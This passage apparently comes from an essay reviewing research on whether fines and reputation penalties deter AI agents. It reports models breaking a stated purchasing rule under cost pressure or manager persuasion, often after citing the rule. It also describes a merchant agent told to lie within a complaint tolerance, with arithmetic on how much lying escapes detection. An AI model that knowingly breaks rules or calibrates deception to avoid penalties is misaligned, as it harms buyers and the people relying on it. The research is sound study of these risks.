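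A large fine did not guarantee compliance either. In another version, the instructions called the rule optional but said that an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. This fine is three times the saving, so compliance is cheaper on average if the chance of detection is above one in three. Four models complied every time, but Gemini 3 Flash complied only 18% of the time. The wording seems to have influenced its choices more than the expected cost did, but the wording and the fine both changed between these versions, so we cannot separate their effects.

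The fine in these tests would have fallen on the company, not the assistant, so the results apply mainly to penalties for deployers. They suggest that a company cannot just tell its agent the legal penalty and expect it to make the right trade-off. The models made simulated purchases under instructions to watch costs, nobody paid a fine, and the twelve models tested did not include the most capable ones of 2026. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning before breaking it, which would be useful evidence for a prosecutor.

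*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studies the agent's own standing in a simulated market, where merchants run by language models can make false claims and lose reputation when buyers complain. Honest merchants get some complaints too, so the penalty starts only above a tolerated rate. This leaves room for a careful liar. Suppose 90% of false claims lead to complaints, 5% of true ones do, and the market tolerates a complaint rate of 7.5%. A merchant that lies a fraction f of the time has a complaint rate of

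0.05 + f × (0.90 − 0.05)

so it can lie about 3% of the time without penalty. If only 30% of false claims led to complaints, it could lie 10% of the time.

In the study's calculations, the harm from a perfectly calculating liar rose from 0.023 to 0.088 when the chance of detecting a lie fell to 30%. But a language model that the researchers told to exploit the tolerance could not judge how far to go. It lied at rates between 0.47 and 0.77, its reputation collapsed, and the harm was 0.24 to 0.35, at least ten times the calculating liar's 0.023. A penalty can limit the damage from such an agent by driving buyers away, but it deters only an agent that can work out how the penalty will affect it.

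Other researchers have used public-goods games, in which each player decides how much to put into a common pot. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) gave groups of four players 20 tokens each per round for ten rounds. Every token in the pot returned 0.4 to each player, so for each token contributed, the contributor lost 0.6 and the group gained 0.6. Human players contribute less over the rounds, but more if they can pay to punish one another. Teo ran the game with versions of Qwen 2.5, a family of fairly small models from Alibaba, and their contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size.

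When players' contributions do not decline, there is less free-riding for punishment to deter. The models also did not change their behavior as the last round approached, even though nobody could punish them after it. Teo cites a benchmark of 25 models that did stop cooperating in the last round of a game with a known end, so newer or larger models may respond to the future more as the theory predicts.

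*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes a game in which players could choose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, contributed 18.71 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 humans averaged in an earlier experiment. Models trained to reason at length tended to free-ride more. Like the humans, the most cooperative models nearly all moved to the group with sanctions. But humans punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while the models' ratios ranged from 0 to 0.88. If agents prefer rewarding good partners to punishing bad ones, many may keep dealing with cheats even when a marketplace relies on them to stop.

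An earlier study, *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), found that agents switched to more cooperative strategies when the researchers stated a heavier penalty. The researchers had written the strategies and assigned them to the agents, and they call the results preliminary. Arbel and colleagues also offer an online simulation in which readers can change the legal penalties and watch models respond. Both show that a model can take a stated penalty into account, but not that it will do so in the middle of a long task when nobody has pointed out the penalty.

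### Building compliance in

Since deterrence is unreliable, a developer could instead try to build an agent that obeys the law whether or not anyone would punish it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues for this approach. It says the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, and developers should design agents that refuse to break important laws, even on their principal's orders. Language models can already read laws in ordinary language and reason about them, so engineers would not have to translate every statute into code.

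O'Keefe and his co-authors care most about high-stakes uses such as government. A human official may refuse an illegal order because he fears prosecution. A perfectly loyal AI agent with nothing to fear would carry it out, so a government could replace reluctant officials with obedient software. An agent that refused illegal orders would restore some of the protection that the officials' fear had provided.

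Deciding when an agent should refuse an order is difficult when the law is unclear. An agent that refuses every order that might be illegal could be useless, but one that refuses only flagrant crimes does not prevent most ordinary breaches. Someone also has to decide which laws count and whose interpretation the agent should follow, and a government that wants obedient software has a reason to make that decision itself.

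In the purchasing experiment, most of the models followed a plainly worded legal rule without any threat, which no theory based on fines would predict. But managers could often persuade them to break it by authorising an exception or stressing the budget, and adding internal compliance rules to the instructions reduced the problem without removing it. Okamoto and colleagues also found that developers' descriptions of how they had trained a model did not predict how well it would comply. A company that wants a law-abiding agent therefore has to test several models under pressure from its own managers. The same tests could help a company find a model that will break the law when pressed, and it may choose that model unless it expects to pay for the violations.
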